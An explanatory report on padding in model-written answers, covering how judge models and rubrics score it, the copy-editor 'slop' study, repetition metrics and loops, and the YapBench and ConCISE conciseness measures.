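# Padding in model-written answers: how it is detected and whether automated judges penalise it

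## What padding is and how a judge model scores an answer

Padding is text that a reader could delete from an answer without losing anything useful. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often pad their answers with lists whose items repeat one another, stock phrases, summaries of three-sentence answers, and unrequested warnings. This wastes readers' time and also money, since developers generally pay for model output by the token (a word or piece of a word). Padding also complicates grading. Models write far more answers than people can check, so developers give much of the checking to another language model, called a judge. Judges' scores help determine how models rank and, during training, which kinds of answer a model learns to give.

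An answer's length does not determine whether it is padded. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who wants a list of every week between late November 2023 and early May 2024. A good answer runs to 23 lines, none of which is padding. In another example, a user asks for the capital of France. The faulty answer is only three sentences long, but it opens with France's location, moves on to its cuisine and architecture, and names Paris only in the last sentence. OpenAI tells its models to avoid "uninformative or redundant text", which is close to a definition of padding. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 edition drops most style rules, so this wording may no longer be company policy.

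A word count alone cannot measure padding because, as Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, it lumps together the text a question needed and the text it did not. They compare each answer with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest response that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. Another approach is to look at information density, which is how much distinct, relevant content an answer carries for its length. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) include density, defined in nearly the same way, in their taxonomy of low-quality machine prose in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*.

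### A constructed example

Suppose someone asks how to keep fresh basil from wilting. Both answers below are inventions, built to differ in padding and in nothing else. The first has two sentences:

> Trim the stems and stand them in water, changing it every two days. Keep the basil out of the fridge, because cold blackens the leaves.

The second has the same content:

> Great question! You want to know how to keep fresh basil from wilting. Here are some key tips:
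>
> - Trim the stems.
> - Stand the stems in water.
> - Make sure the stem ends always sit in water.
> - Change the water every two days, so that you regularly replace it.
> - Keep the basil out of the fridge, because cold blackens the leaves.
> - Avoid refrigeration, which can turn the leaves black.
>
> Keep in mind that every kitchen is different and results may vary. In short, trimmed stems, water changed every two days and no fridge will keep your basil fresh. I hope this helps!

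Count as a claim any separate fact or instruction that bears on the question. The short answer makes five: trim the stems, stand them in water, change the water every two days, avoid the fridge, cold blackens the leaves. It does so in 25 words, a density of 20 claims per 100 words. The padded answer makes the same five in exactly 100 words, a density of 5. (The remark about kitchens does not count, because it would be equally true of any household advice and changes nothing the reader would do.)

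The padded answer contains all the main kinds of padding.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant enumeration | List items that restate one another | "Avoid refrigeration", straight after "Keep the basil out of the fridge" |
| Filler phrases | Stock wording that would fit almost any answer | "Great question!" |
| Meaningless repetition | The same point in new words, with no gain in clarity or emphasis | "so that you regularly replace it" |
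| Restating the question | Telling users what they have just asked | "You want to know how to keep fresh basil from wilting." |
| Unrequested caveats | Warnings or hedges that the reader did not ask for and cannot use | "every kitchen is different and results may vary" |

Real answers are harder to sort. A warning against mixing bleach with ammonia belongs in most cleaning advice, even though the user didn't ask for it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists adding warnings, disclaimers or caveats as a fault only when they "aren't necessary or useful". Repetition needs a similar exemption. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which covers the response habits of models that handle images as well as text, tells raters to count restating a conclusion across several sections as repetition "even if the wording changes". It exempts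 list items that differ in substance and a single closing restatement that ties the reasoning to the answer. A lenient rater might accept the "In short" sentence about basil as such a restatement, but the two bullets about the fridge would still count as repetition.

People who label padding by hand often run into these borderline cases. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) sorted the text of 500 model answers, mostly to factual questions, into six categories. The minimal answer took up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information about 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanation 11.5%, conversational phrases such as "I hope that helps!" around 5%, and redundant text only about 2%. The figure for redundant text is probably too low, because the researchers ran the models with a setting that discourages repeated wording. The two annotators also disagreed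 most about redundancy, particularly where it was mixed in with the answer itself. The paper's example of helpful extra information is a remark, after the word "Paris", that the city is a center of art and culture. Much the same remark appears in the answer about France that OpenAI marks as a violation.

### Three ways to use a judge

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three ways of using a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The order of the answers can sway the judge, so Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge picked different winners.

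In direct assessment, the judge receives one answer and grades it, and the grade depends heavily on what the instructions mention. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reproduces a prompt that asks for a grade from 0 to 100 based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, but not concision. A judge that followed this prompt exactly could give both basil answers the same grade, and clarity is the only criterion on which the padded one might lose points. Other prompts measure padding directly. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a judge works out the minimum needed to answer well, checks whether each paragraph adds something new and useful, and then rates verbosity from 0 to 4. An answer with noticeable repetition or filler gets a 3, and one padded throughout gets a 4. The short basil answer would get a 1 on this scale, and the padded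 one at least a 3.

The third use is rubric-based evaluation. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, usually with a weight for each, and the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer meets presence-based criteria by including something, such as a fact or a warning, and absence-based criteria by avoiding something or by being verifiably correct. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 distinct criteria, the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts without seeing the weights, which are used afterwards to calculate the score.

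Findings about one use of a judge may not apply to another. Pombal and colleagues studied a different bias, the tendency of judges to favor their own output. On a test of instruction-following, they found this bias significantly stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other two uses.

### From verdicts to a score

A weighted sum is still the default way to turn rubric verdicts into a score, although more elaborate formulas exist, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). The score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight available. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid.

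Suppose a rubric for a question about storing basil has three criteria, worth 2.0 in total: telling the reader to stand the stems in water (1.0), telling them to avoid the fridge (0.7) and explaining why (0.3). Both constructed answers meet all three criteria and score 2.0 / 2.0 = 1. A bare "Stand the stems in water" scores 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5. The rubric therefore distinguishes complete answers from incomplete ones, but because no criterion concerns padding, it can't distinguish a concise answer from a padded one, however good the judge is.

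Adding a pitfall, "the answer avoids repeating itself", with a weight of 0.9 raises the total to 2.9 and lowers the padded answer's score to 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) words such criteria as faults with negative weights, but its formula gives the same result here. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a formula that subtracts the penalty and divides by the positive weights alone, which gives (2.0 − 0.9) / 2.0, or 0.55.

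| Answer | Content criteria only | With the pitfall, dividing by all weights | With the pitfall, dividing by positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| "Stand the stems in water." | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

With the pitfall included, the padded answer, which has everything the reader needs, scores only slightly higher than a five-word answer that leaves out the fridge. Raising the pitfall's weight to 1.0 makes the two tie under either formula. Whoever sets the weight of a criterion against padding is therefore also deciding how much missing content a reader should accept for the sake of brevity.

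The judge can also combine the criteria into a score itself, without a fixed formula. In the version that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns a single grade from 1 to 10. They also tried using the same equally weighted criteria for every question, including one that the response be concise. This did worse than rubrics written for each question, which they attributed to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires. Because the whole rubric changed at once, the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the concision criterion alone.

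### From scores to training

Judge scores matter beyond leaderboards because developers also train models on them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can score attempts by checking the answer. For open-ended questions, developers have long used a preference model (also called a reward model), which learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. A newer alternative is to have a judge model score answers against a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had a small model write 16 answers to each prompt, using roughly 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. A judge model scored the answers, and the algorithm adjusted the small model toward answers that scored above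 the average for their prompt and away from those that scored below it. The best version of this method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a judge's grades without a rubric, which gives developers an incentive to train this way.

Training in a loop like this doesn't discourage a habit that the judge overlooks. If the short and padded basil answers both score 1, the update doesn't favor the short one. Among 16 answers of different lengths, the longer ones have more chances to meet a presence-based criterion, so if extra text never lowers the score, training will tend to favor length. This argument rests on the formula, and the size of the effect in practice has to be measured. Preference models can also come to favor longer answers, since the human choices they learn from may lean that way. Researchers call a judge's preference for the longer of two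 equally good answers verbosity bias, and Borisov and colleagues cite several studies that found it.

### Penalize, ignore or reward

A judge penalizes padding if it scores the short basil answer higher than the padded one, ignores padding if it scores them equally, and rewards padding if it scores the padded one higher. If padding is a defect, even a tie is a failure, because the judge has missed a difference in quality.

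Readers may not always treat padding as a defect. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 hardware engineers compare answers from four 2026 models with the accepted human answers to 363 questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The engineers marked 69.1% of the model answers as verbose, compared with 5.8% of the human ones, and 65.7% as redundant, compared with 4.4%. Yet they chose the model's answer as the better reading experience 58.3% of the time and the human's 35.1%.

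Both results warrant caution. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, and the redundancy count includes alternative solutions, which are useful to someone whose first fix fails. Readability is also only one part of quality. Still, the same engineers marked most of the model answers as padded and, more often than not, found the model's answer nicer to read. A judge trained to match their readability votes could learn to favor padded answers, while one trained on their verbosity marks would learn to penalize them.

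## What expert readers mark as "slop", and whether software can find it

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text typical of language models. Much of what people mean by it is padding, such as wordiness, repetition and irrelevance, but a false or disorganized answer can also be slop. Shaib and colleagues surveyed experts about the word's meaning, then had professional copy editors highlight the offending words in news articles and search answers. They also tested software, which mostly failed to find the same faults.

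### What the experts described

Nineteen people answered the survey: six researchers in natural language processing, five writers, three machine learning specialists, two engineers, two linguists and a philosopher. All but one had worked in their field for at least three years, though only 11 had come across the word "slop" in connection with AI. The study team sorted the replies into recurring qualities, merged overlapping ones and, after a pilot with the editors, settled on 11 detailed codes in seven groups.

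| Code | What a reader marks | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words with little information, including filler and generic statements that would fit almost any context | 5 |
| Relevance | Content that doesn't address the question or task, or adds nothing to it | 9 |
| Factuality | False, fabricated or misleading claims | 7 |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 2 |
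| Structure | Repetition of words or points; templatedness, meaning formulaic sentence patterns and layouts | 7 (repetition), 2 (templatedness) |
| Coherence | Disorganized or inconsistent text that takes effort to follow | 6 |
| Tone | Unnatural phrasing, verbosity, needless jargon, or a voice that doesn't suit the occasion | 4 (phrasing), 5 (verbosity), 1 (jargon), 3 (voice) |

Density and relevance are the codes closest to padding, but they describe different faults. The editors' guide illustrates low density with a 33-word sentence that begins "In today's fast-paced modern world" and never names any of the "factors and elements" it mentions. Its example of poor relevance is a reply that lists the health benefits of running when a runner has asked how to improve a marathon time. That reply contains plenty of information, but none that the runner asked for, so a measure of how much information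 a text contains would not catch it.

The taxonomy spreads padding across four of its seven codes, so measuring how much the editors found means checking all four. Repeated list items fall under structure, and verbosity falls under tone, even though the guide defines verbosity as "Excessive wordiness relative to the information conveyed", which is the same thing as low density.

### What the editors read and how they marked it

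The news articles came from an earlier study of whether people can recognize AI writing. Some were real articles from American publications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or o1-pro wrote the others from the headlines, sometimes with instructions to avoid the telltale signs of AI writing. Several models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B, wrote the search answers to 100 real Bing queries, using web passages supplied with each query. Articles averaged 871 words and answers 55. All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the amount of slop in the sample is weak evidence about models in use now.

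Five copy editors took part in the pilot, and three of them, each with 15 to 30 years of experience, did the main annotation. They read each text in full, decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the words at fault and gave each highlight one or more codes. An editor could highlight minor faults in a text and still decide it was not slop. Each editor read 71 articles and 41 answers, and all three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure agreement. The editors made 1,712 highlights in total, but one averaged 12.6 per article and another 3.7.

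All three editors caught an article repeating the same information in different words. It tells readers about a "secret code" printed just beneath the sell-by date on a package, then later tells them to find the secret code, "which is usually near the sell-by date".

### Whether slop is a matter of taste

If slop is only a matter of taste, it is unfair to expect software to find it or to blame a judge model for missing it. The agreement figures give this objection some support.

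The editors seem to have agreed fairly well about where the problems were. Shaib and colleagues measured the share of one editor's highlighted text that overlapped with another's, regardless of the codes assigned, and got 0.80, 0.65 and 0.68 for the three pairs. These figures probably overstate the agreement. The researchers scored each paragraph separately, and the procedure counts a paragraph that neither editor highlighted as perfect agreement. An editor who makes four highlights in an 871-word article leaves most of its paragraphs unmarked.

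Agreement on the overall verdict was much worse. The usual statistic here is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa looks poor when one label is rare, and the editors called only 34% of articles slop on average.

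Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if one label is much more common than the other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether points made in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the points, yet their kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that copes better with lopsided labels, was 0.81 on the same data. But the rarity of the slop label doesn't explain away the disagreement over slop, because AC1 is low there too, at 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42, and a rate of 34% is not very lopsided. Two editors who each called a random 34% of articles slop would agree on 55% of them (0.34² + 0.66²), and the AC1 figures imply that the real editors agreed on somewhere between half and two-thirds.

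The two editors whose highlights overlapped most had the lowest agreement on whether an article was slop. They may have noticed many of the same faults but differed over how many it takes to make an article slop. The instructions left that threshold to them, and they gave the verdict before they started highlighting.

Agreement on individual codes varied a lot. AC1 was 0.76 for factuality and 0.67 for bias, but 0.51 for structure, 0.45 for density, 0.39 for coherence, 0.22 for relevance and 0.20 for tone. Agreement on density and structure also varied widely between pairs of readers. On density, one pair scored 0.94, mostly because the code was absent from nearly all the texts they compared, while the other pairs scored 0.23 and 0.30. On structure, the pairwise scores ranged from −0.15 to 0.47, all below the combined 0.51, which therefore seems to overstate agreement.

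The objection is strong against a yes-or-no slop label and against relevance as a code. It is weaker against specific faults, particularly false claims, which a reader can check. This favors testing judge models on one named fault at a time, with several human readers to show how much disagreement is normal.

### Which faults went with a verdict of slop

Editors were more likely to have called an article slop if it had more highlights (a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for search answers). Shaib and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each code changes the odds of a slop verdict when the others stay the same. Across all the texts, all seven codes raised the odds. Relevance had the largest coefficient, at 0.06, followed by density and tone at 0.05, but these values are too close to support a ranking.

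In news, the significant predictors were density, relevance, bias, coherence and tone, while in the search answers they were factuality and structure. The search answers are weak evidence that people who ask questions don't mind low density. As the researchers point out, the answers were short, and 55 words leave little room for filler or digression. The answers also produced only 192 highlights in total, so there was less data to analyse. A chatbot's reply of several hundred words may be more like the news articles.

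The editors also weighed the faults differently. In the news articles, density was a significant predictor for two of the three editors, and for one of them it was the only significant code. No single code was significant for the editor who highlighted the most.

### Counting repeated words

Some kinds of padding look countable, and repetition most of all. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and a common measure of repetition is the share of n-grams that have already appeared in the text:

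repetition = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

The score is 0 if no run of words recurs, and it approaches 1 as a text repeats itself endlessly. Take a passage that gives one instruction twice:

> Keep fresh basil out of the fridge.

It has 14 words and therefore 11 runs of four words. The first seven runs are all different. The last four ("keep fresh basil out", "fresh basil out of", "basil out of the" and "out of the fridge") have appeared before. The score is 1 − 7/11, or 0.36. Now paraphrase the second sentence:

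> Keep fresh basil out of the fridge. Never store this herb in a refrigerator.

The passage still has 14 words and 11 runs, but no word occurs twice, so all 11 runs are distinct and the score is 1 − 11/11 = 0. Half the passage is still padding, because it gives the same instruction twice.

The constructed basil answers in the previous section show the same thing at a more realistic length. The padded version repeats nearly all of its advice, but none of its 97 four-word runs recurs, so it scores 0, the same as the two-sentence version. Borisov and colleagues compare an answer with a minimal sufficient one, a method that doesn't depend on matching words in this way.

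A compression ratio measures repetition more loosely. The program gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings of characters with short references to their earlier occurrences, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) defines the ratio as original size divided by compressed size, so a higher number means more redundancy. The measure is fast and agrees closely with most slower ways of counting n-grams. It is usually applied to all of a model's outputs joined into one file, to find boilerplate across them rather than repetition within a single answer.

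Length also distorts the compression ratio. In a sample of news stories, the full articles had a ratio of 2.62, compared with 2.37 for their first three sentences. Journalists wrote both, and the ratio was higher for the full articles only because longer text gives gzip more to match. Cutting every text to the same length fixes this, but it also removes the end of a long answer, where a redundant summary is likely to be.

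Surprisingly, machine text can be harder to compress than human text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) inverts the compression ratio, dividing compressed size by original size, and reports 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text. A padding detector based on gzip would have marked the human writing as more redundant.

Software can also look for repeated grammar. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) replaces each word with its part of speech and searches for recurring sequences, which can reveal a formula even when the words change. Shaib and colleagues use this method to measure templatedness. It would help find sentences that all introduce an expert in the same way, but not the two basil sentences, which differ in both grammar and wording.

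Measuring information instead of repetition can also mislead. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) scores density by the number of keywords a program extracts from a response, relative to the response's length. The program nearly always extracted close to its maximum number of keywords, so the score depended almost entirely on word count, falling as responses got longer. The researchers noticed this and did not treat the score as evidence of efficiency.

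### Looping output

Counts of repeated n-grams work much better for detecting loops, the fault that made them popular. Earlier language models often got stuck repeating a phrase until they reached their length limit. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue thousands of web pages and checked whether each continuation ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. With greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token, 73.66% did, compared with 0.28% of human-written text. They found that each repetition made another one more probable. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, chooses at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. With the threshold at 0.95, the share of continuations ending in a loop fell to 0.36%.

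Nucleus sampling changes how a program picks tokens but doesn't change the model. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that models repeat themselves because training rewards predicting the right next token but does little to discourage repetition. They added a training penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to a token that would repeat earlier text. The penalty is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated four-token runs fell from 0.442 to 0.058, compared with 0.006 in human text.

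Some recent models still loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model looped at low temperatures, which make the output less random. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and one with 32 billion in 37%. Higher temperatures removed most loops. Several ordinary chat models looped little.

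Models can fall into repetition loops even at default settings. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) found that Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 16% when prompts called for structured output, such as data records. For prose, the rates were 0% and 7%. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes loops in models with up to 31 billion parameters, including a "soft" kind in which the structure of a numbered list persists. These are open models that are small by current standards, so the results don't show how often the leading commercial models loop.

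Penalizing repeated words as a model writes can make the text worse, because good text also repeats words. In the same 2026 study of loops, a strong repetition penalty made 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task run to the maximum length with deteriorating syntax. It also changed the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". Counting repeated words flags repetition that a program or a table needs and misses a point restated in different words.

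Reasoning models can produce both paraphrased and verbatim repetition in the same output. In one example from Pipis and colleagues, a model derived the same fact about a word puzzle again and again, then began repeating one statement verbatim. An n-gram count would catch the verbatim repetition but could miss much of the repeated derivation before it. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that methods designed for n-gram repetition miss loops that repeat the same meaning in different words.

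### Three automatic tests for slop

Recognizing machine-written text is a different task from recognizing slop, and often an easier one. In a robustness check on commercial web posts, *SlopShape* (2026) identified at least 247 of 250 AI-written posts and wrongly flagged 15 to 18 of 235 human ones. But a detector of AI authorship can't stand in for a measure of quality, because people can also write slop and AI writing can be good. Shaib and colleagues tested three kinds of software against the editors' judgments of quality.

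The researchers first used simple linear models to rank texts by how likely they were to be slop. The models combined text statistics, including word counts, compression ratios, readability scores, the proportion of subjective words, and surprisal, which is how unpredictable each word is to a small language model. Their average precision was 0.52 for news and 0.55 for search answers. Average precision is the share of flagged texts that really were slop, averaged over looser and stricter cutoffs. A random ranking would have scored about 0.25 and 0.27, so the statistics helped, but roughly half of the flags would still be wrong. This is partly because relevance, coherence and tone, three of the five codes that predicted slop in news, have no reliable automatic measure.

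The Writing Quality Reward Model, trained on experts' annotations of individual paragraphs, did no better. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with the slop verdict for news and 0.15 for search answers. Their correlation with the number of faults the editors highlighted was higher, at 0.48 for news and 0.19 for search answers. Most texts scored between 5.5 and 7.5, which leaves little room to separate good writing from bad.

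The third approach was to prompt language models as judges. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the editors' guide, with its definitions and examples, and classified each text as slop or not.

| Judge | Share of texts called slop | Precision | Recall | Kappa with editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

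Precision here is the share of a judge's slop verdicts that matched the editors', and recall is the share of the editors' slop verdicts that the judge found. Since the editors called about 34% of the texts slop, a judge that flagged texts at random would have a precision of about 0.34, and none of the three judges was far from that. A kappa near zero doesn't on its own show that a judge is bad, because one pair of editors scored 0.06 and another scored below zero. The judges' leniency is harder to excuse, since the editors called texts slop more than four times as often as GPT-5 did and about eleven times as often as DeepSeek-V3.

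Models did no better when asked to identify the exact words at fault. GPT-5's precision and recall, measured by character overlap with the editors' highlights, stayed below 0.2 in every setup, including one with five worked examples. The examples barely changed which passages it picked. o3-mini's explanations of its choices focused on density and mostly omitted the relevance, coherence and tone problems that the editors had marked.

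GPT-5 had been lenient, labelling 8% of texts slop, but it became too strict when the researchers changed the question. They gave it the guide one code at a time and asked it to extract matching passages. It then marked low density in every text, where the editors had marked it in 32%, and poor relevance in 91%, where the editors had marked it in 27%. A judge this sensitive to wording needs calibrating against human readers before its count of padded passages means much, even when "slop" is split into named faults. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer judges may well do better, but sensitivity to wording is worth checking in any judge.

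Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned a small model (7 billion parameters) on the editors' highlights and on similar annotations from earlier research. On unseen texts, its precision was 0.33 and its recall was 0.22. It did better than a prompted GPT-5, but the editors had not highlighted two-thirds of what it marked, and it missed more than three-quarters of what they had highlighted.

Slop may be easier to detect when it is defined more narrowly. *Science or Slop?* (2026) defines slop in research papers as a list of specific defects and measures those. Its measure tracked human reviewers' ratings more clearly than did the AI-text detectors and automated reviewers it was compared with. However, peer reviewers rate a paper's soundness and contribution as well as its prose, so agreement with their ratings doesn't prove that the measure detects padding in particular.

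## Comparing an answer with a shorter one that says enough

Measuring length is much easier than recognizing padding, which neither word counts nor prompted judges did well. If a short answer already tells readers what they need, a program can subtract its length from that of a longer answer to find the surplus. The difficulty is getting the short answer. People can write one for each question in advance, or a language model can produce one by compressing the longer answer.

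### YapBench

Borisov and colleagues built YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that call for a very short reply. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty, such as "help", "42" or a string of emoji, and need only a request for clarification or a brief acknowledgment. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. The researchers wrote an answer to each prompt, which they call the baseline, and trimmed it until another cut would have made it wrong or unclear. If they kept disagreeing about how much was enough, they rewrote or dropped the prompt.

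The YapScore of an answer is the number of characters by which it exceeds the baseline:

YapScore = max(0, length of answer − length of baseline)

Borisov and colleagues count characters because models differ in how they split text into tokens. They leave out formatting symbols and the reasoning that some models write before their final answer. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median YapScores in the three categories.

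The five prompts in this example and their baselines follow YapBench's, the answers are invented, and the numbers in brackets are lengths in characters.

| Prompt | Baseline | Answer | YapScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | What do you need help with? (27) | Of course! What do you need help with? I can answer questions, write code or edit text. (87) | 60 |
| Who wrote 1984? | George Orwell (13) | George Orwell (13) | 0 |
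| What is the freezing point of water in Celsius? | 0°C (3) | Water freezes at 0°C. (21) | 18 |
| What is the largest planet in our solar system? | Jupiter (7) | Jupiter is the largest planet. It is a gas giant, more than twice as massive as all the other planets combined. (111) | 104 |
| Count lines in file.txt using wc | `wc -l file.txt` (14) | `wc -l file.txt` (the -l flag counts lines) (41) | 27 |

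The medians are 60 for the unclear prompt, 18 for the three facts and 27 for the command, so the YapIndex is (60 + 18 + 27) / 3 = 35. The answer about Jupiter has the largest surplus, yet it could be ten times as long without changing the index. Medians stop a few very long answers from dominating the score, but they also mean that a model could give very long answers to nearly half the prompts in a category and still score well.

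### How much 76 models added

Borisov and colleagues tested 62 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 76 entries. Each model received each prompt on its own, with no other instructions. The results date from January 2026, so they include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 but no models released since. The team also runs a live leaderboard for newer models.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the most concise, with a YapIndex of 22.7. GLM-4.5 was the wordiest, at 1,427. The median entry added around 274 characters, or roughly 45 words, to an answer that needed a few words at most. Only 13 entries scored below 100. GLM-4.7 came fourth with 66.3, but the margin of error was about 41 either way, so small differences in rank mean little.

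Few models were brief in every category. GPT-5 had the smallest surplus of any model on factual questions (8.5 characters) but added 272.5 characters on unclear inputs. Grok 4.1 Fast added 27 characters on unclear inputs and 4 on code, but 263 on factual questions. GPT-4 Turbo added 63 on factual questions and 616 on code. The YapIndex averages the categories, so a developer choosing a model for one kind of task would do better to use the score for that category.

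When the input is unclear, the typical failure is to guess at a topic instead of asking what the user meant, and many models do this. Gemini 3 Flash responded to "42" with a survey covering Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of rainbows and Jackie Robinson's shirt. DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning for the prompt "1" mentioned asking for clarification, but settled on facts about the number one as the "helpful and engaging response".

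Models also give longer answers when a question arrives in pieces. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that work with images and text, a model's first answer to a partly specified question averaged 86 characters in the text-only conditions, compared with 18 when the whole question came in a single message.

On factual questions, the extra text is mostly context the user didn't ask for. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "Who discovered penicillin?" with "That's an excellent question!", Fleming's name, several paragraphs on the drug's development and the Nobel Prize, and a summary. On coding prompts, models tend to add a tutorial to the command. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly gave `git status` as the command for checking a project's status, then explained what it displays, made up sample output and listed variations.

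Turning reasoning on usually made little difference to the visible answer. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, went from 97 to 99. But Qwen-Plus rose from 267 to 800, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 426 to 215.

Borisov and colleagues also calculated what the surplus cost at December 2025 prices. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cost the most, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 was the third most concise model, but its tokens were so expensive that its surplus still cost $1.39.

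### Whether newer models are terser

Across the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier (correlation 0.21). Release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation in wordiness, and with so few models, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance. Comparing successive versions of the same model is more informative.

| Model line | YapIndex, oldest version first |
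|---|---|
| GPT | 3.5 Turbo: 23; 4: 51; 4 Turbo: 253; 4o: 167; 4.1: 168; 5: 101; 5.1: 112; 5.2: 87 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5: 540; 3: 226 |
| GLM | 4.5: 1,427; 4.6: 931; 4.7: 66 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5: 200; 4.5: 285 |
| Claude Haiku | 3.5: 401; 4.5: 333 |

OpenAI's main models got much wordier up to GPT-4 Turbo and then became terser again, though none has been as terse as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most other model lines also became terser in 2025. So making models more capable doesn't seem to inevitably make them wordier on simple questions. Borisov and colleagues attribute the wordiness to post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's style, but their data can't show which part of that training is responsible.

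The newer models do write more in longer pieces such as essays. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave 2026 models the same essay prompts other researchers had given 2024 models. On health misinformation, GPT-3.5 had averaged around 300 words per text and GPT-4o around 590. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged about 1,260, even though a length limit cut off about 16% of its texts. Claude Haiku changed much less, from around 870 words in version 3.5 to 950 in version 4.5. An essay prompt has no shortest sufficient answer to compare against, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth is padding.

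### Compressing the answer

Writing baselines by hand is slow and only possible for questions chosen in advance. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure that needs no baseline. It is based on the idea that an answer is concise if removing any word would harm its meaning or accuracy.

A language model first writes three shorter versions of the answer:

1. an abstractive summary, which restates the main ideas in new words;
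2. an extractive summary, which keeps only the most relevant sentences, unchanged;
3. a pruned text, which deletes every word that isn't essential.

A model then checks, with a yes or no for each version, whether the meaning is the same as the original answer's and whether all names, dates and places are still there. (The paper doesn't explain what happens to a version that fails.) The score is the average share of the original words that the three versions keep:

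ConCISE = (words in abstractive summary + words in extractive summary + words in pruned text) / (3 × words in answer)

The score is 1 if nothing can be cut from the answer, and it falls as more can be cut. The paper defines the quantities in the formula as the words removed, but that would give the wordiest answers the highest scores. The results make sense only if the formula uses the words kept.

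The two basil answers from the first section illustrate the score. The padded one has 100 words. The 25-word short answer would be a good abstractive summary of it. An extractive summary could keep four of the bullets, at 32 words, and a pruned text might be "Trim stems. Stand in water. Change water every two days. Keep basil out of fridge, because cold blackens leaves", at 19. The padded answer's score is therefore (25 + 32 + 19) / 300 = 0.25. The short answer has little left to cut, so its three versions might have 17, 25 and 18 words, which would give it a score of 60 / 75, or 0.80.

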